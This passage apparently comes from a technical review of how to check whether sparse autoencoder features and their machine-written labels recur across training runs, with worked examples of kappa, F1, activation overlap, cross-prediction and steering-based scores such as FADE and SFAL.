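The paper reports that this method beats matching by decoder direction, based partly on judged labels. But an explainer writes those labels from text that strongly activates the feature, and the new method also uses strong activations to choose pairs. It would therefore tend to produce pairs with similar labels even if it were no better at finding features that do the same job in the model. The matches may still be correct, but a test that uses neither labels nor activating text would be more convincing.

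### Labels across training checkpoints

Labels and decoder directions may be less closely linked while the model itself is still training. Stecher and colleagues found that features' firing patterns settle long before their decoder directions do. If labels follow firing, a feature could have similar labels early and late in training even though the cosine between its early and late directions is close to zero, but this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

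In Song and colleagues' experiment, pairs with such low cosines had an average label similarity of about 2 out of 10. Both runs used the same model, so a low cosine usually meant that the matching procedure had found no real counterpart. Between checkpoints, a low cosine can also mean that the same feature's direction has changed. Researchers therefore can't use the relation between cosine and label similarity across seeds to judge whether labels at two checkpoints are as similar as they should be.

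## Human-assigned categories as a benchmark

Researchers can compare labels, decoder directions and firing patterns without asking anyone what a unit means. Human judgments provide an outside standard, and researchers collect them in three ways. In some studies, people sort units into a fixed list of categories. In others, they rate how well a label fits. In a third kind, people mark which concepts appear in a set of inputs without seeing any units, and a program looks for units that fire where a concept is present.

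### What sorting, rating and annotating can validate

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted SAE features into categories to study why language models predict human brain activity. They trained the SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that most strongly activated each feature, with a little context, and assigned the feature to one of five categories. Semantic features respond to meaning, syntactic features to grammatical role, and lexical features to surface form, such as a suffix. Prediction features track how uncertain the model is about the next token, and "other" is for features without a consistent pattern. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features, 100 from each category.

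If the sorting is reliable, people can apply the categories consistently to the same evidence, but two features in the same category may still mean quite different things. For example, Guo and colleagues' semantic category includes one feature that fires on "dog", "house" and "car" and another that fires on "sad", "joy" and "dread".

Rating a label gives more specific information because the rater compares one description with actual text. However, the rating validates the label only for the passages the rater saw, which may not include passages where the feature activates weakly.

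If people annotate the inputs, a unit can be tested without describing it in words. For example, if they have marked which photographs in a set show a bird with a striped breast, a program can count how often the unit fires on those photographs and how often it fires on the rest. This tests the unit directly, including how often it fails to fire on a striped breast, but only for concepts that somebody thought to mark.

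### Cohen's kappa

Two people who sort at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree more often if they put most units in one category. Cohen's kappa, the measure behind the calibrated score for labels, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c a_c\,b_c .$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the two people agree, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of units that each of them puts in category $c$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each person assigned categories at random in those same shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

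In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report that their two annotators disagreed on 14% of the features, so $p_o$ is 0.86. Suppose both annotators put 60% of the features in one category, 15% in each of two others and 5% in each of the last two. Chance agreement would be 0.41, and kappa would be 0.45/0.59 = 0.76. If they had instead put 90% in one category and 2.5% in each of the other four, chance agreement would be 0.8125, because two people assigning categories at random in those proportions would agree on about 81% of the features. Kappa would then be only 0.25, with the same raw agreement.

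The real shares are much more even. In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, 41% of features were semantic, 22% syntactic, 18% prediction, 11% lexical and 8% other. With these shares, 14% disagreement gives a kappa of 0.81, which matches the value Guo and colleagues report.

The paper is less clear about who agreed with whom. Elsewhere it gives the same 14% as the disagreement between the annotators and GPT-4, but its table comparing GPT-4's categories with the human ones shows them disagreeing on 21.4% of features, a kappa of 0.73. Guo and colleagues also report a kappa for each of the five categories, and four of these can be recomputed from the same table (0.83 for syntactic, 0.80 for lexical, 0.78 for semantic and 0.74 for prediction). These four therefore measure how often people confirmed GPT-4's choice, not how often two people independently made the same choice.

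The lower value for prediction features is unsurprising. Guo and colleagues define this category by a correlation above 0.5 between a feature's activity and the model's uncertainty, which nobody can determine from a few lines of text. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, and moving it would change the category of some features even though the features themselves stayed the same. Lowering it to 0.3 would raise the share of prediction features from 18% to 24%, and raising it to 0.7 would reduce the share to 11%.

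Raw agreement may overstate a judge's reliability more in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method that discourages SAEs from spreading one concept over several features. The paper used GPT-5-mini to predict from a label whether a feature would fire on new text, and compared its answers with people's. The answers matched 97.3% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and people and the model said yes about equally often, then only 5% or 6% of the answers were yes. A judge that always said no would then have matched people about 94% of the time.

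Disagreement between annotators limits how much agreement a stability study can find, just as variation between repeated labels does. Suppose one person sorts the features from one training run and another person sorts those from a second run. If the two would disagree on 14% of features when looking at the same ones, they would assign the same category to at most about 86% of perfectly matched pairs.

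### How well people agree about labels

Ratings of labels raise similar problems. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, what the model tends to produce when the feature is turned up, and how the two are connected. Two of the paper's authors rated 40 of these interpretations without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings of how plausible the stated connection was, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a weighted kappa of 0.841. They also classified the relation between input and output as equivalent, as a shift between different but connected meanings, or as a break with no coherent connection. They agreed on this classification for 70% of features, with an unweighted kappa of 0.576.

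Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. The version Liu and colleagues use is

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of features rated $i$ by the first person and $j$ by the second, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters use all five points equally often, agree exactly on 60% of features and differ by one point on the rest. Their ordinary kappa is 0.50, but their weighted kappa is 0.90.

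The gap between 0.841 and 0.576 is therefore partly due to the different formulas. The formulas can't explain all of it, because the ordinary kappa was still 0.826 when Liu and colleagues reduced the plausibility ratings to pass (at least 4) or fail. The raters agreed more on whether an explanation was convincing than on what kind of relation it described.

Even 0.576 slightly overstates the agreement. It implies a chance agreement of 29%, and with three categories this can fall below a third only if the two raters use the categories with different frequencies. The lower chance agreement raises kappa. If their frequencies had matched, 70% agreement would have given a kappa of at most 0.55. Liu and colleagues call their result substantial, but by a common convention a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". With only 40 features, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction.

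The raters were also specialists who knew the project. Their agreement is good evidence that two people with the same training interpret the explanations similarly, but weaker evidence that an outside user would interpret them the same way.

Paulo and colleagues used human ratings for another purpose, to find out which automatic scores to trust. People compared 81 labels with a total of 700 passages, at least five per label, and chose one of four answers: the label has nothing to do with the text, is vaguely related to it, gives an incomplete description, or describes the tokens on which the feature is active. The researchers averaged the answers for each label and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from five automatic scores.

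| Automatic score | What it tests | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.69 |
| Simulation | predicted strength of activation on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | whether a passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | whether the label makes activating text easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | whether the label's embedding is close to those of activating passages | 0.32 |

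Fuzzing may do best because the top answer on the human scale also concerns particular tokens. But with 81 labels, each of the higher correlations has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so its lead over detection could be chance. The gap between fuzzing and the embedding score is much harder to explain that way. (This is no direct evidence against comparing two labels by their embeddings, since the embedding score compares a label with passages.)

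None of these correlations could reach 1 unless the human averages were perfectly repeatable. If averages from a second group of raters correlated at 0.7 with those from the first, even an ideal automatic score could only reach about $\sqrt{0.7}=0.84$. A correlation of 0.69 would be quite good in that case, but less so if the raters were nearly unanimous.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation scoring to image models by captioning small patches of each picture and giving the captions to a language model. To check the method, they had 16 survey participants describe two SAE features from pictures and then predict how strongly each feature would respond to new pictures. Over 14 pictures, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.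 The true correlation could therefore be weak or very strong, and two features are far too few to represent an SAE.

Agreement on a short label can hide disagreement about where the concept ends. Most participants identified the concepts as "branches" and "water", as the language model did, yet the accuracy of their predictions for the water feature averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.31. People who wrote roughly the same word evidently had different ideas of when the feature would fire. Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that participants who correctly predicted no response on some pictures had written more detailed descriptions.

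### Matching units to annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs for image models against two existing sets of annotated photographs. CUB has 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and COCO records which objects appear in everyday scenes.

Their basic measure is the F1 score. Precision is the share of a feature's activating images that contain the concept, recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the feature, and

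$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

Suppose 100 images show a dog, and a feature fires on 40 of them and on 10 other images. Its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.4 and its F1 score 0.53. If a second feature fires on 40 of the remaining dog images and on 10 different images without dogs, the two together cover 80 dog images with 20 errors, and their F1 score is 0.8. Matching only one feature to each concept would miss this gain, so Klotz and colleagues add features one by one, each chosen to cover what is still missing, and stop when the score no longer improves. Their main experiments allow up to three features per concept.

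The group counts as active when any of its features fires. This works for a concept that an SAE has split into cases, such as breeds of dog. It works less well for their example of "striped belly", because a group with one feature for stripes and another for bellies would be active on every striped wing and plain belly.

A larger SAE has more features, so it will match more concepts by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights. They also compare the SAEs with linear classifiers trained directly on the image model's activations. All of the SAEs did much worse than the classifiers on the bird attributes, so a concept that matches no feature may still be present in the model in a form that the SAE did not separate out.

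A feature can also match a category only because two things often appear together in the photographs. A feature that fires on water might match "webbed feet" because ducks are usually photographed swimming. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They then checked whether changing the breast from solid to spotted switched on the features matched to "spotted" and switched off those matched to "solid". If the "spotted" features switched on in a net 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switched off in a net 50%, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

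The two tests sometimes disagreed. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, matches with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited pictures peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Across all SAE designs and sizes, the two scores rose together on birds. On everyday scenes, they were nearly unrelated when groups of features could match a concept and negatively related when only one feature could. Agreement with human annotations thus measures how well a unit correlates with a concept. This is valuable, but it can improve while the unit's response to the concept itself gets worse.

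The annotations also contain errors. If annotators mark only 80 of the 100 images that show a concept, a feature that fires on exactly those 100 images has a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.89. A feature that fires on only the 80 marked images would get a perfect score despite missing the other 20. Klotz and colleagues accept that the quality and detail of the annotations limit what their method can find.

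### Patterns in random directions

High agreement between people shows that others would repeat a judgement (reliability), but not that the judgement measures what a researcher takes it to measure (validity). Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2021 BERT experiment, mentioned in the first section, is the best-known demonstration of this difference for language models.

Annotators there reported a pattern for 80% of real coordinates, 82% of random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. A reported pattern therefore doesn't distinguish a real coordinate from a random direction. It shows only that the sentences have something in common, probably because sentences at the far end of any direction tend to lie close together in the model's activations, where similar sentences are close together.

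Kappa can't detect this problem, because two annotators might agree perfectly, and correctly, that the top sentences for a random direction are all about sport. Agreement on one corpus also doesn't show that a description will hold on another, as the coordinate whose description changed with the corpus illustrates. Finding a describable feature in each of two training runs is therefore little evidence of stability. The evidence has to come from whether the descriptions correspond.

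Later studies have used stricter controls, though not always the same one. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among image patches, and the language model's average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. This control corresponds to the random sentences in the BERT experiment. The drop shows that the score depends on the captions' content, but a random direction might still score well.

The untrained SAEs that Klotz and colleagues used are closer to random directions. When they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, match scores against the human annotations fell clearly and the response to edited pictures dropped almost to zero, but an existing measure of how similar a feature's activating images are to one another hardly changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found much the same weakness in people, since similar inputs are easy to find along any direction.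 Annotated concepts work better because people fixed them in advance and the score counts every image, including those on which the feature should have fired but did not.

The same kind of control is less reassuring in language models, because machine-written labels could also score well on Gerasimov and colleagues' randomly initialised GPT-2.

Agreement between two models does not show that their categories are valid. Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus sort 200 features that GPT-4 had already sorted, and the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.84. They agreed more closely on semantic, syntactic and lexical features than GPT-4 and people did. The models may apply the definitions more consistently than people do, or they may share habits that people do not. Guo and colleagues say that such checks cannot rule out a blind spot common to the models.

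A better argument for Guo and colleagues' categories is that they predict brain responses, which played no part in the sorting. The semantic features alone predicted these responses with a correlation of 0.285, compared with at most 0.20 for the same number of randomly chosen features. When Guo and colleagues reassigned 20% of the categories at random, semantic features still made the largest separate contribution, although it shrank by about a quarter. But this validates the categories only as groups. Mislabelling one feature among thousands makes little difference to a group average, but it determines the result of a test of whether that particular feature recurs.

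### Categories that are too broad

Broad categories make features look more stable than they are. Two features drawn at random from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL have a 27% chance of sharing one of Guo and colleagues' five categories. If 42% of matched pairs are real counterparts, as Paulo and Belrose found for one SAE, and the rest are random pairings, then 58% will share a category. If one category held 90% of features, the figure would be 89%, even with the same share of real counterparts.

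Applying kappa to the pairs helps. If a share $s$ of pairs are real counterparts that always have the same category, and the others agree only by chance, then

$$p_o=s+(1-s)\,p_e \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \kappa=s .$$

Kappa is 0.42 in both examples, as it should be. In practice it would probably be too high, because matched features are near neighbours and so are more likely than random pairs to belong to the same category. Errors in sorting features into categories would lower it.

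Results about whole categories can also be stable when individual features are not. Guo and colleagues trained their SAEs with three seeds and report that every measure had a standard deviation below 0.003 across them. This supports their conclusions about the brain, but it would also be compatible with every individual feature changing between seeds, provided each new set contained about as many semantic features and they were about as informative.

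Annotated concepts can mislead in the same way when they are broad. Suppose 100 images show a dog. A feature from one run fires on 50 of them, a feature from another run fires on the other 50, and neither fires on anything else. Each has an F1 score of 0.67 for "dog" and may well be the best match in its SAE. A researcher who matched features by concept would then pair two features that never fire on the same image. Finer annotations, such as breed, might separate them, but people apply fine distinctions less consistently, which lowers the ceiling.

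### Units that fit no category

Some units may also not fit any category on a fixed list. In GPT-2 XL, the share of features that GPT-4 put in "other" rose from 8% in layer 24 to 23% in layer 44, the last layer Guo and colleagues examined. Two matched features that are both labeled "other" count as agreeing, even though all they have in common is that neither fit a named category.

People and GPT-4 also agreed least on the "Other" category, with a reported kappa of 0.58. The annotators moved 38 of the 100 features that GPT-4 had put there into one of the four named categories. They may have noticed real patterns that GPT-4 missed. But after the BERT experiment, it is hard to rule out that some of these features look meaningful only because people are good at finding something in common.

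A benchmark based on annotated concepts leaves out features that match none of them. Klotz and colleagues, for example, average their score over concepts, so unmatched features have no effect on it. Even with all 312 bird attributes and three features for each, at most 936 of an SAE's 4,096 features could affect the score. The remaining features, at least 3,160 of them, could be different in every training run without changing the result. Some may represent things that photographers or bird guides never name, and others may be useless, but the benchmark does not distinguish between them.

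Whether an SAE recovers the same units twice should be judged mostly by the units' directions and firing patterns rather than by human categories, because a unit can recur in every run without corresponding to any human concept.

Many people use labels to act on a model, for example to monitor it for a dangerous topic or to remove a feature that reacts to irrelevant details. They need to know what a feature is about in terms they can check. A feature that changes slightly but still covers the topic may be good enough for them, whereas one that recurs perfectly is of little use if nobody can describe it. Because these labels have to make sense to people, cosine similarity cannot replace human judgement in assessing them.

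How fine the categories need to be depends on the decision. Guo and colleagues' five categories might be enough for an engineer who wants to leave out every feature that responds only to spelling, since it does no harm if one lexical feature replaces another between runs. But "semantic" is far too broad if the engineer wants to reuse a monitor for one topic after retraining. Even if the old and new features share a concept annotation, it should come with a count of the inputs on which they disagree.

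## Testing what paired units do

We can count the inputs on which two features disagree by running both on the same text and recording when each one fires. This requires no labels.

### When two units fire

Activation overlap is the number of inputs on which both units fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose units A and B each fire on 100 of 100,000 passages, with 20 passages in common. At least one of them fires on 180 passages, so the overlap is 20/180 = 0.11. The formula leaves out passages on which neither fires. If those counted as agreement, A and B would agree on 99.84% of passages because both rarely fire.

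Correlation takes into account how strongly the units fire, so it can differ greatly from the overlap. If A and B both reach an activation of 10 on the 20 shared passages and only 1 on their other 80, their correlation is 0.96. Neither number alone shows that the units share their strong activations and differ on the weak ones. Computing the overlap at several thresholds would show this, because the overlap rises to 1 once activations below 5 are excluded.

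Both measures depend on what counts as an input. In the phrase "a cup of coffee", one unit may fire on "cup" and another on "coffee". They overlap perfectly if each passage is one input, but not at all if each token is a separate input.

The measured overlap between two features' activations also depends on the corpus. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, examined 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that were listed as dead on Neuronpedia, a public database of features and labels. They built prompts from words that each feature's direction promotes or suppresses in the model's output. Of the features from the residual stream (the sum that passes from layer to layer), 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only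 a start-of-text marker and one other token, so these features may still be irrelevant to ordinary text. But if a feature never activates on one corpus, zero overlap with a supposed counterpart is weak evidence that the two differ.

### Testing a label against a unit

The simulation, detection and fuzzing scores from the earlier sections all test a label against a unit's firing. The scorer judges whole passages in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing, and in simulation it estimates how strongly the unit fires on every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to run simulation.

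Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word, but nearly any passage contains such a verb, so it could not tell which passages would activate the feature.

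Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing required the scorer to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text, while simulation required it to predict which part of the address activates the feature. Two features that fire on different parts of an address could therefore share this label and both score well on fuzzing.

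Van der Ben and colleagues found that all three scores can vary considerably when the passages change. The passages also tend to be too easy. Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random non-activating passage rarely contains anything like the feature's concept. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in one context. They cite earlier work in which a significant share of labels failed to separate similar features, and suggest using those similar features to find harder counterexamples.

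### Using one unit's label to predict the other

Cross-prediction applies that idea to a matched pair by testing unit A's label on unit B. If A's label predicts B as well as B's own label does, the difference in their wording probably doesn't matter. Song and colleagues' examples include two features whose labels described the same spot in a function definition in different words, and cross-prediction would be a good test for them.

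A good cross-prediction score does not show that the units are the same, though. Suppose that A and B from the earlier example are both labelled "coffee", but A mostly fires on people drinking coffee and B mostly on coffee as a crop. (The numbers are invented, but the next section discusses real coffee features in Llama 3.1.) Of the 100,000 passages, 200 mention coffee:

| Passages | Number | A fires | B fires | Prediction from "coffee" |
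|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units fire | 20 | yes | yes | fires |
| Only A fires | 80 | yes | no | fires |
| Only B fires | 80 | no | yes | fires |
| Coffee, but neither fires | 20 | no | no | fires |
| No coffee | 99,800 | no | no | silent |

The label correctly predicts all 100 passages that activate A. It is wrong about 100 of the other 99,900, but a random sample of 100 non-activating passages would contain, on average, only 0.1 of these errors, so the detection score would be almost perfect. The same is true for B. The labels therefore pass cross-prediction in both directions, even though the units' overlap is only 0.11.

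Only the 160 passages on which exactly one unit fires show the difference between A and B. On these, "coffee" always predicts that A fires, which is right 80 times and wrong 80 times, and it does just as badly for B. A more specific label like "people drinking coffee" would be right about A on most of the 160 and wrong about B on the same ones, because a prediction that is correct for one unit is incorrect for the other. An accuracy near 50% therefore means that the label doesn't help tell the units apart.

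If there are only three such passages, an accuracy of 50% is no cause for concern, and the disagreement may come from weak activations near the threshold. If there are many, a researcher can give them to the explainer and ask for two labels that separate the units. The researcher should then test the new labels on other passages, since an explainer can usually find some difference between two small sets of text.

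### Scores that tolerate broad labels

The coffee label is too broad for either unit, and some scores barely penalise this. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two sanity checks to identify such scores. They start with a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, although it also fits three that do not. The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every picture of a dog, but it misses the cat. The overlap between the label's pictures and the neuron's is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 only for "pet". (Klotz and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the unit as a predictor of the concept.)

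The extra-labels check takes the inputs that a correct label applies to and adds an equal number of random inputs. The missing-labels check removes half of the correctly labelled inputs at random. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in each check. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on real vision and language models, and on idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The five that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because it never fell when they added labels.

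Balanced accuracy, the average of a label's accuracy on activating and on non-activating inputs, also failed the extra-labels check, dropping in only 54% of the experimental cases. A detection test with equal numbers of activating and random non-activating passages estimates this quantity, so it should have the same weakness. The coffee label has a balanced accuracy of 0.9995, but its F1 score is 0.67 and its overlap with the unit is 0.5, so either of those measures would reveal the problem.

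Simulation usually has this weakness for another reason, which is that researchers often test it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages instead of a fair sample. Pearson correlation passed on a fair sample, but with the mixture, the score fell in only 60% of the experimental cases with extra labels. Correlation was also worse at identifying the right concept for neurons whose function was known, averaging 0.66 with the mixture and 0.88 with a fair sample, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

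Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is only a minimum requirement. The random extra labels are also less natural than a real broad label, whose additional inputs have something in common. However, a follow-up test with real broader categories gave nearly identical results.

Measuring the F1 score of the coffee label on all the passages is impractical because a scorer would have to read 100,000 passages for one feature. For a matched pair, reading only the 160 passages on which the units disagree is much less work and gives a more useful answer. Finding those passages only requires running the model and the SAEs.

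### What the units cause

Two units can fire on the same text and still affect the model differently. Steering tests this by raising a unit's activation while the model writes. Intervention scoring then asks whether the resulting text makes the unit's label more likely:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{steered text})-\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

If steering raises the average log-probability of "coffee" from −6 to −4, the score is 2. Paulo and colleagues used 30 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token where the feature fired, and had the model generate up to eight more tokens. They compared features at equal steering strength, measured by how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, because steering almost any feature strongly enough can produce repetitive text that is easy to describe. Shuffled labels and features from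 a random SAE scored lower, which suggests the score measures something real.

An explainer wrote two labels for each feature, one from activating text for fuzzing and one from the tokens that steering made more likely for intervention scoring. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Because the two scores rate different labels, the correlation doesn't show that a label that predicts firing well tends to predict steering badly. Intervention scores were generally low in early layers, so a low score there is poor evidence that two units lack a common effect.

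Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In their input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation than the other five. This test is lenient, since a label passes even if only one of the first five sentences activates the feature, as long as the other nine sentences do not.

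In one output test, a judge sees a label and three sets of text, one generated while steering the labelled feature and two while steering random features. The judge has to pick the set that matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time when given ordinary labels, which are based on text that activates the feature.

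Two other methods write labels from a feature's effects. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, then gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Token change raises the feature's activation on random text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Vocabulary projection labels passed the output test 57% of the time, and token change labels passed 55% of the time. Both generally did worse than ordinary labels on the input test. Combining the evidence used for both kinds of label, ordinary and effect-based, gave the best overall results.

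The most relevant result for stability comes from 100 features that had one label from activating text (the input label) and one from vocabulary projection (the output label), each of which had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for only 41 features. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23, the labels described complementary aspects of the feature. For example, one feature fires on competition in business and makes the model more likely to write about war, and it seems to represent phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

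Labelling one SAE's features from inputs and another's from outputs would therefore distort a comparison, much as mixing two sampling methods does. Using vocabulary projection for both creates a different problem if a researcher has matched the features by decoder direction. The projected tokens depend only on that direction and the model, so features with almost the same direction will get almost the same tokens. Agreement between their labels then adds very little information beyond the cosine similarity.

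The output test also needs harder alternatives. Steering either coffee unit might produce text about coffee, which the judge could easily distinguish from text about two random topics. A comparison of A with B should therefore include a set produced by steering B among the alternatives. Steering each unit at equal strength on the same prompts and comparing the changes in next-token probabilities is more direct and needs no labels. Removing the units is a useful additional test, because steering may push a unit to levels that never occur naturally.

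### FADE and the disagreement between its measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine input and output tests in a framework with four measures. They ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the rater.

Clarity asks whether the label is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes passages from the label, and the framework compares their activations with those on random natural passages. Responsiveness uses natural text only. The rater classifies passages as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it, and the framework drops the middle group and compares the activations of the other two. Both measures use

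$$G=|2q-1|,$$

where $q$ is the probability that a random passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random passage without it. (The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a feature that stayed silent on everything would get a perfect score. The calculation presumably has to count ties as half.)

Purity uses the same rated passages to measure how far the strongest activations are reserved for the concept. Faithfulness measures steering. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any steering strength, then

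$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

With $R_0$ at 10% and $R_{\max}$ at 28%, the score is 0.2. Choosing the best of several strengths can raise the score by chance, and the measure misses features that suppress a concept. It also does not check whether the steered text is coherent.

The four measures can disagree because they use different text. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Most sentences that a language model writes about belts do not activate it, so clarity is low. The natural passages that activate it most strongly contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. If the sentences generated from the coffee label resembled the 200 coffee passages, half would activate A, giving it a clarity of about 0.5, and B would get the same score. Clarity can show that a label is too broad, but comparing the two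 clarity scores would not show that A and B differ.

A label that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If a feature fires on all coffee and its label is "espresso", every sentence generated from that label may activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated text generally favour overly specific labels for this reason.

The next table compares three kinds of labels for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The unembedding labels come from the tokens that a feature directly promotes, much like vocabulary projection.

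| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels from Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' labels from activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Unembedding labels | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better input labels did not improve faithfulness, as expected if these labels describe only when a feature fires. The same two sets of input labels score 0.17 on faithfulness elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a few hundredths deserve little weight. Ordinary neurons of the same model scored only about 0.01 on faithfulness, although their labels had higher clarity than those of the SAE features.

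A label can have a high simulation score and still have problems that the other measures detect. Puri and colleagues examined existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and worse purity.

Puri and colleagues also found that the clarity of their labels fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the number of SAE features rose from about 16,000 to 65,000. They suspect that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely than the explainer can express. If they are right, comparing labels should produce more false matches like the coffee pair as SAEs grow.

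### SFAL and the company a feature keeps

*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) compares two lists of neighbours for each feature. One contains the features with the most similar label embeddings, and the other contains the features that most often fire in the same 256-token chunks of text. *SFAL* measures this co-firing with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For the coffee units, the coefficient would be 0.20 on the 100,000 passages.

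The SFAL score measures how well the two lists agree, with more weight on the top positions. Suppose the two features closest to a given feature by firing are those for espresso and cafés, while the ranking by label is espresso, tea, cafés. With a yes-or-no version of the score, the label ranking gets $1+0+1/\log_2 4=1.5$ points. The best possible ranking would get $1+1/\log_2 3=1.63$, so the score is $1.5/1.63=0.92$.

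Four experts rated how well labels for 100 sampled features matched their strongest activations. On Gemma 2 9B, the best version of SFAL had a rank correlation of 0.63 with these ratings, compared with 0.56 for fuzzing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best version equalled fuzzing at 0.60, and the others were lower. Mercorio and colleagues chose features to cover the whole range of SFAL scores, which tends to increase SFAL's own correlation, and the 0.07 gap on Gemma could easily be chance with a sample of this size. The method's clearest benefit is that it needs little compute, since their experiments took two hours on one GPU.

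SFAL can fail when features often appear together but mean different things. Mercorio and colleagues give the example of a verb and its object. The score also does not measure causation, although the paper calls the second list the "functional" neighbourhood.

Comparing the neighbours of two matched units could reveal differences that their shared label does not show. For example, A might often fire near features for cups and cafés, while B often fires near features for farms and exports. Mercorio and colleagues did not test this comparison across training runs, and it would require matching the neighbours first. Measuring activation overlap is simpler and more direct when both units can be run on the same text.

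### Choosing the next test

In the table below, behaviour "agrees" only if the units fire on largely the same inputs and have similar effects when a researcher steers or removes them. If they fire together but have different effects, the pair belongs in the right-hand column, and the next step is to write labels from their outputs. Labels "agree" if they are about as similar as repeated labels for one unit.

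| | Behaviour agrees | Behaviour differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels agree** | Supports a stable meaning on the inputs and outputs tested. Next, repeat the comparison on a different corpus, and check that close neighbours in the same SAE do not match equally well. | Supports a shared topic at most. The label may be too broad or may miss the units' effects. Next, test it on the inputs on which exactly one unit fires, then use those inputs to write more specific labels. |
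| **Labels differ** | Supports a stable unit with inconsistent labels. Next, test each label on the other unit, and label both again several times with the same explainer and prompt. | Supports no claim that this pair is stable, but does not show that the concept has disappeared. Next, look for a better match, including a group of features that together cover the same inputs. |

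## Where labels and behaviour come apart

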